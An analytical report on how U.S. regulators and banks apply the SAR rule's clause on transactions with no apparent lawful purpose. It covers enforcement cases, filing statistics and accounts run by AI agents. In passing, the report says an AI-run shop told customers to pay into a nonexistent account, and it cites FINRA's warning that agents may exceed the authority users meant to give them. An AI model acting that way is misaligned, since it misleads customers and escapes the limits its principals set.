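In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, a penalty the U.S. Treasury (2024) called its largest ever against a bank. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank had spent too little on compliance for years and left trillions of dollars of transactions outside its monitoring system. The bank also failed to file timely and accurate SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

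FinCEN quoted the bank version of the clause, but many of its examples involve serious crime. One customer laundered cash through the bank's branches and gave gift cards to employees. A branch employee took bribes to open accounts, and criminals used some of them to launder drug money. Other accounts were linked to human trafficking at massage parlors.

Two examples come closer to a penalty for unexplained activity alone. The first is a set of businesses that FinCEN called Customer Group C, which said they worked in sales finance and real estate. They told the bank to expect annual sales of no more than $1 million and wire transfers of no more than $25,000. They then moved more than $1 billion through their accounts, mostly over nine months. Over $650 million came from an international crypto exchange, and FinCEN wrote that the bank did not know the "purpose, ultimate originators, and source"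 of this money.

This fits both parts of the clause. The activity was far out of line with what the customers had told the bank to expect, and the bank had no explanation for it. FinCEN didn't name a crime in its account of the group, but even here the bank had warning signs beyond the missing explanation. It filed nothing until law enforcement had made several inquiries, and a financial regulator had already ordered an affiliate to shut down and sell its assets for the benefit of investors. The money also moved quickly through countries that FinCEN considers high-risk.

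The second example is a better candidate. TD Bank opened hundreds of accounts for a Pennsylvania company that claimed to be a travel agency, without clearly understanding what the company would do or with whom. The bank filed nearly 2,000 routine reports on more than $85 million of the company's large cash transactions, but no SARs on that activity. FinCEN objected that the cash activity, including withdrawals at foreign ATMs, was inconsistent with this type of business. It mentioned no crime or police inquiry.

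FinCEN therefore thinks that a bank can violate the SAR rule by failing to report activity that doesn't fit a customer's business, even if nobody has identified an offense. The example is a limited precedent for an AI's earnings, because heavy cash use and withdrawals abroad are familiar signs of money laundering, and a travel agency has no obvious need for either. The case also takes up only one paragraph of a long order, so nobody can say how much of the penalty, if any, depended on it.

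The order also suggests what FinCEN expects of an explanation. TD Bank's investigators closed alerts about a group of precious-metals dealers when the other party's name included a word such as "jewels", on the theory that businesses in the same industry trade with each other. FinCEN faulted them for closing alerts this way even when there were other red flags, such as excessive cash. In another case, a bank employee said that cash passing through a personal account was for payments on behalf of family in Cuba. FinCEN noted that no receipts supported this.

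A reasonable explanation must therefore fit the facts, and when the facts are troubling, a bank should want some evidence for it. An account holder with contracts and invoices for an AI's work would be much better placed than either of these customers to show where the money came from.

### Crypto businesses

Two penalties against crypto businesses would be the natural place to look for a reading of the MSB version of the clause. The larger came in November 2023, when FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty and five years of outside monitoring on Binance, a crypto exchange. The Treasury said that Binance had never filed a SAR, as Sun reported in *Binance Penalties Include a Number of Crypto Industry Firsts*.

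The other is against Paxful, a platform where people traded crypto directly with one another. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $3.5 million. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that Paxful filed no SARs until November 2019 and that its leaders told employees not to file them. FinCEN counted more than $500 million in suspicious transactions. The transactions involved illicit actors and high-risk jurisdictions, including people from Iran and North Korea, according to Orrick's *FinCEN fines virtual currency platform $3.5M for BSA violations* (2025). The Department of Justice brought a parallel case.

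Neither the Binance nor the Paxful case shows much about how FinCEN reads the clause. A business that files nothing for years breaks the SAR rule on any reading, so FinCEN didn't have to decide which transactions the clause covers. A harder case would involve an exchange that, unlike Binance or Paxful, reported suspected crime diligently but ignored lawful-looking accounts it couldn't explain.

### Other penalties in 2026

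The other large penalties of 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. In October, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failures that included not filing SARs. The suspected crimes behind the case included Chinese money-laundering networks and illicit finance along the southwest border, according to *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026). The OCC imposed a separate $750 million penalty. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that regulators also fined American Express $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in "potentially illicit activity".

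UBS Financial Services agreed in August to pay $125 million, surpassing Canaccord's penalty as the largest against a broker-dealer. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* attributes the penalty largely to the firm's failure to make changes after a 2018 order. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that FinCEN also found the firm had not properly considered the risks in the source of wealth of some customers with ties to Russia and Latin America. An AI that earned its money honestly can usually address that concern by showing where the money came from.

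In April 2026, the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose payment-processing business had grown faster than its safeguards. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, the bank must hire a consultant to check whether it should have filed more SARs. The summary mentions neither a customer's crime nor a fine. A regulator can thus make a bank search its old transactions for missing reports before anyone has shown that a customer did something wrong. But the order was about weak controls over cross-border payments, and the OCC didn't penalize the bank for leaving a lawful account unexplained.

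### How much the penalties prove

None of these penalties was based on activity that was unexplained but otherwise looked lawful. The travel agency case comes closest, but the unexplained activity there was of a kind associated with money laundering. In the other cases, the institution had usually missed fraud, drug money or sanctions evasion, or had neglected its controls so badly that FinCEN didn't need to argue about individual transactions.

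This is weak evidence that FinCEN reads the clause narrowly, as requiring a suspected violation of law, because missing SARs tend to come to light when authorities investigate the customer. Canaccord's failures became easy to demonstrate once prosecutors and the SEC had charged the people behind the stocks, and TD Bank started reporting Customer Group C after the police asked about it. No prosecution or subpoena will lead investigators to a lawful account that a bank failed to report, so FinCEN would probably have few such cases even if it believed the clause covered them.

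The orders also have less legal weight than their size suggests, because they are settlements. FinCEN and the institution agreed on the text, and no judge tested FinCEN's reading of the rule. Institutions settle for reasons that include cost and the wish to move past a scandal. Bank of America admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against it, whereas TD Bank admitted only what it had already conceded in its criminal plea agreements. Another bank could argue that FinCEN was wrong about the travel agency, and a court would not have to defer to the settlement.

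FinCEN described all these violations as willful. It explained in the TD Bank order that willfulness in civil cases under the BSA includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, and that the institution need not have known it was breaking the law. Even so, it would be hard to call a bank reckless for misjudging one strange account that it had investigated carefully.

This record is only partly reassuring for a bank deciding what to do about an AI-run account, because the bank can't know whether a crime will be discovered later. If one is, investigators will review the file, and every question the bank left unanswered will look like a warning it ignored. Otherwise, the bank will probably never hear about the account again, whether or not it filed a suspicious-activity report.

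## How banks apply the clause and why they report so much

Bank employees apply the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause far more often than judges or FinCEN's lawyers do. They usually start from a software alert, know little about the customer, and have limited time to find an explanation. If they don't find one, filing a report costs the bank little compared with what it could lose by not filing.

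### From the customer profile to an alert

Suppose a woman opens an account for her mobile dog-grooming business. She tells the bank to expect about $6,000 a month, mostly in card payments from pet owners nearby. The bank records this, along with her occupation and address, as her customer profile.

The customer limb depends on this profile because a bank with a million customers can judge what is normal for one of them only from its records. At first, those records are mostly what the customer told the bank. Later they also include the account's history, so if the groomer's business grows slowly, the bank will come to expect more activity in her account.

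The customer therefore has some control over what the bank will later find unusual. If the groomer had told the bank she expected $60,000 a month from corporate clients, a large transfer from a company would have fit her profile. A bank might doubt that forecast from a groomer but would have less reason to doubt it from a software business.

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the work behind a SAR into six stages: monitoring accounts, reviewing alerts, turning some alerts into cases, reviewing the cases, recording decisions not to file, and filing. Banks don't have to organize the work this way, but FinCEN believed a SAR generally requires these tasks.

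Banks can monitor transactions manually or with fully automated systems. Software can compare the size, timing and destination of payments with the customer's profile, but it can't observe their purpose. Alerts therefore normally flag unusual transactions, and reviewers consider purpose only after an alert. This makes the purpose limb narrower in practice than on paper, because a pointless transaction that looks ordinary will probably never reach a reviewer.

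In April, a company in another state sends the groomer three transfers of $9,000 each, and the software raises an alert.

### From an alert to a report

An analyst first decides whether the alert is a false positive. The groomer's alert isn't obviously one, so the analyst opens a case and gathers whatever might explain the transfers, such as the groomer's past transactions and public records about the company that paid her. A more senior employee, or at some banks a committee, then decides whether to file a report.

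The bank may also ask her. Because banks must keep SARs secret, they might be wary of questions that could make a customer suspect one. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank supervisors issued a joint statement which, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, says a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money as long as it doesn't reveal a SAR. The statement didn't create a duty to ask, but a bank that skips an obvious question can no longer plausibly blame the secrecy rules.

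If the groomer replies that she trained staff for a chain of pet shops and sends the contract, the bank can close the case. If she says only that the money is private, and the bank finds no other explanation, it will probably file a report.

FinCEN's best figure for how often cases end in a report comes from 2018, when the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, published estimates from 13 banks with at least $50 billion in assets each. On average, they filed SARs on 42 percent of their cases. The share of alerts that became reports must have been lower, perhaps much lower, because the banks had discarded the false positives before opening cases. FinCEN gave no figure for alerts and said it lacked the detailed information to estimate what they cost to review.

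FinCEN applied the 42 percent rate to every type of institution and estimated that filers had reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 and closed 3.2 million of them without a report. It estimated that the final review took 20 minutes on average, excluding the work of assembling the case. That is still little time to decide whether a stranger's transactions have a reasonable explanation.

The SAR form has boxes for types of suspicious activity and a space for a narrative. In the groomer's case, the bank might tick the boxes for a transaction out of pattern for the customer and a transaction with no apparent purpose. The narrative would describe the transfers, what the bank knew about her business, and her refusal to explain.

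Narratives are usually short. In 2019, about 44 percent took up no more than half a page, and another 39 percent no more than a page. FinCEN sampled long narratives from two of the largest filers other than banks and credit unions. It found that 94 percent were long because they listed transactions the filer seemed to have tracked automatically, so a longer narrative doesn't necessarily reflect more thought.

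If the suspicious activity continues, the bank reports it again, normally for each further 90 days. These follow-ups made up 15 percent of all SARs in 2019. They would matter for an account that earns money every month, because a bank that couldn't explain the income in March would probably still be unable to explain it in June.

### The box for transactions with no apparent purpose

The SAR form has a box for a "transaction with no apparent economic, business, or lawful purpose". FinCEN publishes how often filers tick each box, and these counts are the best available measure of how widely institutions use the clause.

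They are a rough measure. A bank can tick this box on a report about drug money, and it can file under the clause without ticking it. The customer limb also has its own approximate counterpart, the box for a transaction "out of pattern" for the customer. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Suspicious Activity Reports Surge* (2023) gives these counts for all types of filer:

| Year | "No apparent purpose" box | Approximate share of original SARs | "Out of pattern" box |
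|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 313,124 | 13% | 231,967 |
| 2020 | 430,669 | 17% | 307,971 |
| 2021 | 686,481 | 22% | 402,180 |
| 2022 | 780,057 | 22% | 420,854 |

The shares in the third column are the counts in the second divided by each year's total of original SARs, which excludes follow-ups. By 2021, filers were ticking the "no apparent purpose" box more often than any other on the form. Its count rose by about 150 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the number of original SARs rose by a little over 50 percent. General growth in reporting therefore explains only part of the increase.

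The box has stayed near the top, ranking second in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *SARs report 2024*. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts it second for banks, savings associations and credit unions in 2025, with 9.04 percent, just behind suspicion about the source of funds, with 9.08 percent.

The drop from 22 percent to 9 percent is probably not real. Forvis Mazars seems to have calculated the box's share of all ticked boxes, and most reports have more than one ticked. By that measure, the share for all filers in 2022 was about 8 percent. Even if the 9.04 percent is a share of reports, banks and credit unions ticked the box on about 198,000 SARs in 2025. If it is a share of ticked boxes, and they ticked as many per report as all filers did in 2022, the number of SARs was closer to half a million.

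The published totals count each box separately, so they don't show how often a bank ticks this box and no other. That count would be more useful, since those reports would come closest to being based only on a transaction's lack of visible purpose. FinCEN found that 60 percent of the SARs from 2019 identified no more than two suspicious activities, but it didn't break the 60 percent down by activity.

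### From 15,000 reports a year to four million

In 2025, institutions of all kinds filed more than 4.1 million original SARs, against FinCEN's 1996 estimate of 15,000 a year from banks.

The 2025 total includes reports from MSBs, casinos, brokers and others that now file too. It also includes check fraud and other crimes that banks must report to their supervisors anyway, whereas the estimate seems to have covered only reports under FinCEN's own rule. A fairer comparison is with the 2.193 million original SARs from banks, savings associations and credit unions, which is still 146 times the estimate. These institutions checked the "no apparent purpose" box on at least 13 times as many reports as FinCEN had expected in total.

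Follow-ups and corrections add to the volume. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million SARs, which apparently includes both. The web version, *Year in Review for FY 2025*, attributes 2.8 million of these SARs to banks and other depository institutions and 1.26 million to MSBs.

Ten filers, six of them banks and four money services businesses, accounted for nearly half of all SARs in 2019, while more than half of all filers sent fewer than ten reports each. The top ten still filed about 45 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. National figures for the clause therefore depend heavily on how a few compliance departments fill in the form. The surge in use of the "no apparent purpose" box after 2019 may partly reflect a change of habit at some of them.

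### Defensive filing

Defensive filing means reporting doubtful activity mainly to avoid being penalized for not reporting it. Banks have a strong incentive to do this because a report costs very little compared with a penalty like TD Bank's $1.3 billion. In its 2024 *Supporting Statement* on the paperwork burden of SARs, FinCEN estimated that each report takes 1.98 hours and costs about $75. One commenter, who had surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets, put the time at 21.41 hours, which would cost about $800 at the same wage. FinCEN doubted that this was typical of smaller institutions.

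Filing also carries little other risk, since customers can't sue over a SAR and normally never learn of it. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." The Thomson Reuters Institute wrote that a thinly supported SAR carries no regulatory risk, which is a little too strong, because the court in *Alpine* held a broker liable for SARs that left out important facts. But a bank can deal with that risk by writing a fuller report, so it is hardly a reason not to file.

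The clause makes it hard to tell defensive filing from ordinary compliance. The institute identified three boxes that filers commonly tick on defensive reports: no apparent purpose, suspicion about the source of funds, and out of pattern for the customer. The first and third closely match the clause's two limbs. On the broad reading, a bank may have to report a transaction it can't explain even if it doubts that anything is wrong. A report filed after a serious search for an explanation failed could therefore look the same as one filed because filing was quicker than searching.

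The institute estimated that these "grey-area" reports make up about 20 percent of all filings, but this also seems to be a share of ticked boxes rather than of reports. Because one report can have all three boxes ticked, the share of 2022 reports with at least one of them ticked could be anywhere from about 22 to 50 percent. Many of those reports will also have described a suspected crime, so even the lower figure may overstate how many were defensive.

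The institute thinks analysts could resolve a significant part of these cases if they had enough time and data, including answers from customers. If that is right, many transactions fail the explanation test because banks don't investigate them enough, and the size of a bank's compliance staff partly determines which customers it reports.

AI could lead banks to file more reports or fewer. Butler describes systems in which several AI agents take a case from screening to the finished report, and expects them to increase filings sharply over the next two to four years. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens. The same systems could also search records and compare documents with little effort, which should help them find explanations that a hurried analyst would miss. But a bank gains more from processing extra cases than from clearing them, so Butler's prediction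 seems more likely unless the incentives change.

### Closing the account

The SAR rule doesn't require a bank to close a reported account or freeze the money. But if the bank keeps the customer, it has to keep monitoring the account and may have to file again. If the customer turns out to be a criminal, the earlier SARs will show that the bank had doubts and kept the account open. Closing the account limits both problems, and may cost less than a proper investigation when the customer brings in little profit.

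It is hard to measure how often this happens, because banks can't say which closures followed a SAR. The September 2026 joint statement lets them tell a customer that a closure or delay may relate to suspected fraud, and discuss the underlying transactions. This helps less when the bank doesn't suspect fraud but doesn't understand the account. The bank could still tell the customer it doesn't understand the account, and perhaps get an explanation before closing it.

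A customer who loses one account can try to open another, and the new bank won't see the old bank's SAR. Federal law lets institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 have registered to do so, and over 65,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025 mentioned such sharing. The program is poorly suited to money that looks lawful but is unexplained, so the new bank may have to assess the customer without any information from the old one.

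### How much the government uses the reports

FinCEN publishes many figures on how agencies use BSA reports, but none shows what share of SARs anyone has read. In fiscal year 2025, authorized users searched the database nearly 64 million times. Most searches came from agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and a search doesn't necessarily mean that someone read a report.

The figures from the IRS's criminal investigators are more informative. They searched BSA data in 94 percent of their cases that year, and nearly 80 percent of the investigations they opened had a main subject who was associated with a SAR. But only 11.7 percent began with a BSA report of any kind, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so roughly one investigation in ten started with a SAR.

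At the FBI, the share of active investigations with a link to a SAR or a cash report ranged from 15.1 percent in international terrorism to 47.6 percent in organized drug crime. Subjects in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 SARs in total, less than half a percent of the 4.8 million that institutions filed. This suggests that most SARs don't concern anyone the FBI is investigating at the time, though they may still be useful to the many other agencies that use the database.

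FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool. Of these, 91 percent found the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, and 86 percent said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The respondents were also people who use the data, so the survey provides little evidence about reports that nobody looks up.

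Outsiders are more skeptical. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) concluded that investigators apparently use only a very small share of the reports, though it warned against reading too much into one year's figures. In 2024, some institutions asked FinCEN to disclose more about how law enforcement uses SARs. Richards made a similar complaint about reports on marijuana businesses, which banks have filed under special guidance since 2014. The public still can't tell whether those reports have helped investigators.

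Law enforcement replies that a SAR may prove useful years later, when its subject comes up in another case. The IRS figures support this to some extent. Investigators search SARs in nearly every case, including the many that began some other way, which they would have little reason to do if SARs mattered only as tips. A report can also be useful as part of a large set. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of crypto investment scams that drew on 33,904 BSA reports spanning more than two years.

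But the IRS investigates financial crime, and people who commit it are much more likely than others to have had SARs filed on them. Institutions have also filed more than 47 million SARs since 1996, so some matches will be coincidences. And the bank has to keep its supporting documents for only five years, so an investigator who finds the groomer's SAR after that may have little more than half a page of narrative.

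If a report is about lawful but unexplained money, the reply holds only if something later gives an investigator a reason to read it, such as a crime by the account holder or reports from other banks that reveal a pattern. Otherwise the SAR will probably stay unread in the database.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, regulators have tried to reduce low-value reporting. The changes they had adopted or proposed for banks by early December 2026 leave the clause as it was, and FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025 still lists it among the circumstances in which a bank must file. The reforms affect how much checking a bank must do and how much it risks by not filing.

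In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank supervisors published answers to common questions about SARs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented them as part of an effort to address banks' "pain points", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, agencies release FAQ on suspicious activity reporting requirements* (2025). One answer concerned customers who split up cash deposits to avoid a report. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that regulators still want banks to detect this, but don't want them to file SARs routinely based on amounts alone.

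Two other answers dealt with suspicious activity that continues after a SAR. A bank can rely on its normal monitoring to notice it. If the bank does file follow-ups on the standard timetable, the first is due by day 150 after it first detected the activity. According to the National Law Review, the initial SAR is due by day 30, the next 90-day period ends on day 120, and the bank then has another 30 days to file.

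This could matter for an account with a steady, unexplained income. If a bank had to review the account every 90 days, it would keep asking what explains the income. If it relies on monitoring software instead, it may stop noticing the income, because after a year of identical deposits the software has nothing new to flag. Fewer people would then apply the rule to that account, even though the rule's standard is the same.

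Regulators also confirmed that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file, although FinCEN had encouraged banks to do so. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that this documentation took 25 minutes per case, so skipping it makes closing a case without a report faster. Banks may keep writing these notes because, under the clause, a record of the explanation that satisfied the analyst is the best evidence that the bank had one.

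The larger reform is an April 2026 proposal on banks' anti-money-laundering programs. According to FinCEN, once a bank had properly established its program, supervisors could take certain actions over how the bank ran it only for the most serious deficiencies. They would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of those actions. The Federal Reserve did not join that proposal but issued its own version in July, which would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and leave aside "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

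FinCEN also accepted in the proposal that institutions can't detect and report everything, as JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes. Misjudging one odd but lawful account would be a good example of an isolated failure. If the rule takes effect, a bank should have less to fear from not reporting such an account, and so less reason to file defensively.

Banks still face the old incentives despite the proposal. It would not change the SAR requirements themselves, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*. The duty to file would remain separate from the duty to run a good program, as it was in *Alpine*. FinCEN also doesn't appear to have adopted the rule by early December 2026, and it proposed to give institutions 12 months to comply after it does.

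FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on customer due diligence would change how banks identify the people who own or control a business customer. For example, banks would no longer have to collect the same ownership information each time a business opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that the changes don't extend to other BSA requirements, so they would not change the customer limb. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

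The most recent change is a temporary filing extension. After a disruption to its filing system, FinCEN announced on November 24 that institutions that file in batches could send certain overdue reports until December 30, ABA Banking Journal reported. The extension does not change what they must report.

A higher dollar threshold would make a more lasting difference. Six of the nine comments FinCEN received in its 2024 review of SAR paperwork included requests for one, some because of inflation, and the Treasury has said it might raise the figure. That would remove many reports on small, odd payments like the groomer's. It would do less for an account that earns steadily, because its deposits would eventually add up to any threshold.

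## How AI agents hold money and what supervisors have said

By late 2026, an ordinary customer could give an AI agent a brokerage account, a credit card or a crypto wallet. Regulators had published a good deal about how banks and brokers use AI in their own work, but much less about customers who let an AI run their accounts.

### How an agent gets access to money

The crudest way for a customer to give an AI agent access to an account is to share the password. The agent then logs in as the customer would, and the bank may not know that an agent is involved.

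Payment companies have built products for AI agents. In 2025, Mastercard launched Agent Pay, which gives agents digital tokens to start payments within set limits, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*. Visa worked with Ramp on a protocol for agents that handle corporate expenses, and Meow Technologies launched what it called the first banking platform for agents.

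The table shows which institution would have to file a SAR in each case and what that institution is likely to know about who chose a transaction.

| How the agent reaches the money | Who has a SAR duty | What the filer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own bank login | The bank | Often only that someone used the login |
| A brokerage account opened for an agent | The broker | That an agent has access, and which orders it placed |
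| A card reserved for an agent | The bank that issued the card | Which card paid, and perhaps that an agent started the payment |
| A company's bank account | The bank | Which authorized user or software key sent the payment |
| A wallet whose key a crypto firm holds | The firm, usually as an MSB | Which customer's wallet paid, and perhaps that software sent the instruction |
| A wallet whose key only the agent or its owner holds | Nobody | There is no filer |

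A credit card lets an AI agent spend money but not save it, so the agent's earnings are more likely to build up elsewhere. A company's account is the obvious place for business income. If the company's bookkeeper and its AI use the same login, the bank can't tell their payments apart.

Wallets from crypto firms are harder to classify. A firm that holds the key and moves the money on instruction is much like an exchange, so the MSB version of the clause normally applies to it. A firm that only supplies the software, and can't move the money by itself, generally doesn't have to file suspicious-activity reports.

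Shared logins also make it hard to tell an agent from a thief, who would also use the customer's password. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in criminals taking over accounts with stolen credentials. A bank that notices software operating an account at strange hours could reasonably suspect theft. The customer can resolve that suspicion by confirming that the agent is hers, but the bank may still not know what the agent is doing.

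### Robinhood's accounts for agents

The best-documented product comes from the broker Robinhood, which announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account and a virtual credit card (Robinhood, 2026). The agents are made by other companies (Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, for example) and connect through an open standard for linking AI systems to outside software.

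According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in the customer's dedicated individual account, but it can see the balances and past transactions in all the customer's Robinhood accounts. It can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask for approval. Robinhood nevertheless tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours".

Robinhood's contract also assigns any gains, losses and taxes to the customer. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says Robinhood's disclosures suggest that customers would even be responsible for the AI's violations of law, but adds that such terms don't resolve the harder regulatory questions. For example, a broker owes the duty to file SARs to the government, so a customer can't release the broker from it by accepting the risk.

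Several companies share the duty to report suspicious activity. Two registered broker-dealers handle the stock trades, one of them as the clearing firm. Robinhood Crypto, which would normally be a money services business (MSB), handles the crypto trades. Coastal Community Bank issues the credit card. If one agent traded stocks, bought crypto and made purchases with the card, its transactions could come under three versions of the SAR rule. The version for crypto would not include the test of whether a transaction is the sort the particular customer would normally be expected to make.

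If an AI agent's trade or payment looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. That is more than most banks know about a customer's payments. But Robinhood offers this review to help with fraud and disputes, and states that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It would still have to monitor the transactions, as any broker must.

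A customer's instructions to an agent may not explain its trades. If she told it to "grow this account" and it bought shares in forty small companies, Robinhood could see the request and the purchases but might not see the agent's reasoning. The company that runs the AI may have a fuller record, but AI developers have no duty to file SARs, and their own terms govern the data customers share with them.

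### How much money agents have handled

Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, The Information reported. Most of those who opened one seemed to be experimenting, and some used the agent mainly for research. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 customers with these accounts, which held over $100 million. Finder cites a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

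The second-quarter figures average roughly $1,000 per customer, well below the brokers' $5,000 reporting threshold. But an agent can buy and sell with the same money many times, and the later figures average about $8,000 of trades per customer. Even a small account can therefore pass the threshold if the broker has reason to add its trades together.

Not all of these accounts are run by AI, since Finder notes that Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. The totals also don't show whether the agents made money.

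Two experiments from 2025 give a better idea of what agents did when left alone. In the first, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. By Anthropic's account, the business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. In a second phase, newer models mostly stopped losing money.

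In the second experiment, a trading contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives for a little over two weeks that autumn. Nobody approved the trades. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent, and four of the six models lost money. The models traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralized exchange where people trade from wallets they control, so there may have been no institution with a duty to report the trading.

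These results are poor evidence of what agents can earn now, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable. They do show that a company can easily give a model real money and let it make the decisions, and that the sums can be large enough to reach a SAR threshold.

The people who supplied the money in both experiments could say exactly what it was for, so neither is a case of an AI accumulating money on its own without explanation. Most of Robinhood's customers could presumably say that they are investing.

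### What FinCEN and the bank supervisors have said

FinCEN and the Treasury have mostly discussed AI as a tool for criminals or banks. In September 2025, FinCEN director Andrea Gacki told a House subcommittee that fraudsters were using AI, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Director Cites ‘Urgent Need to Modernize’ AML Amid New Threats*. In a March 2026 report to Congress, the Treasury called well-governed technology a potential "force multiplier" against money laundering. Its examples included AI that investigates suspicious activity and drafts SAR narratives, according to Middesk's *How FinCEN is pushing banks to use AI in AML*.

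In April, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC revised their guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models, but left out generative AI and AI agents because the technology is still new and changing quickly. That decision is about banks' own systems and doesn't exempt a customer who uses an agent, or the bank that holds her account, from anything in the BSA.

These statements include no policy on accounts run by AI. They indicate that a bank may use AI to investigate a strange account, but they give no guidance on how to treat an account that is strange because of the customer's own AI.

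### What FINRA and the SEC have said

FINRA has paid closer attention to agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from January 2026, its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, described the kinds that brokerage firms were starting to use, including agents that place trades and agents that look for money laundering. He warned that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that how they reached a decision can be hard to trace.

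Ruppert was writing about firms' agents, but a customer's agent can have both problems. A trained compliance team may struggle to reconstruct why its own agent did something, so a customer with a chatbot subscription will probably do no better when her broker asks.

FINRA went further in its 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, 2026. A quarter of its member firms had told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to Almazora's summary, FINRA suggested that firms keep detailed logs of what agents do, give someone clear authority to shut them down, and keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes.

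Robinhood lets customers' agents trade, while FINRA suggests that firms withhold that access from their own agents. These positions are compatible because a customer's agent can lose only what is in one account, whereas a firm's agent might reach thousands of accounts. But if FINRA sees agents that trade with little human involvement as a risk inside firms, it could easily come to see customers' agents the same way.

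In June, seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about brokers that let AI agents trade for retail customers. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had approved these services, what safeguards it required, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reported finding no public reply by August 13.

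The letter doesn't mention SARs, but one of its questions is whether a customer's use of an outside agent limits any of a broker's duties under the securities laws. Those duties include complying with Rule 17a-8, which the SEC enforced against Alpine Securities over deficient SARs, so a complete answer would have to cover suspicious-activity reporting. Using an agent most likely doesn't change the reporting duty, because the SAR rule for brokers makes no exception for trades chosen by software.

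### No official reading of the clause for AI-run accounts

A limited search of FinCEN and FINRA publications through early December 2026 found no statement applying the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause to an account run by an AI. The search did not cover every regulator, and an examiner may have raised the matter privately with a bank. But a bank seeking public guidance from the agency that wrote the clause would apparently have to rely on the general rule.

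The international standards don't seem to help either. Under the FATF's "travel rule", institutions pass on information about the sender and recipient of a transfer. KPMG advises firms to apply the rule to agents' crypto payments where relevant. The receiving institution would then learn whose money it was, but not who or what decided to send it.

### Proposals to identify the agent

Some people in the industry want banks to check the agent as well as the customer. They call this "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks banks already do.

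In December 2025, Zor Gorelov of Klaros Group, a financial services advisory firm, gave the example of a woman who asks an AI assistant to look at her checking account every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. He points out in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that such transfers could confuse monitoring systems, which compare activity with how people normally behave.

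Gorelov would have banks verify where an agent comes from and who owns it, record what the customer has allowed it to do, and monitor it for as long as it has access. Banks would also have to ensure that its reasoning can be traced and that its actions comply with legal and ethical standards. He thinks the BSA "might require" banks to link each agent to a verified customer. Banks could probably meet that requirement easily where the customer connects the agent through an official product.

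KPMG's *Your money, their agent* recommends something similar. A bank should know who built the agent, which data and tools it uses, what it may do and how to switch it off. KPMG also lists warning signs, such as:

- an agent that opens accounts at several institutions in quick succession
- many small transfers just under a reporting limit
- payments that go round in circles between agents, or have "no clear business purpose"
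- an account that becomes extremely active right after it opens, with no sign of a human using it

KPMG's warning about purpose is close to the clause's wording, but it concerns transfers between agents. None of the nine signs on KPMG's list describes money that comes in and stays. KPMG is mostly concerned about agents that move money too fast or in too many pieces, which is reasonable because hijacked agents and launderers would both do that.

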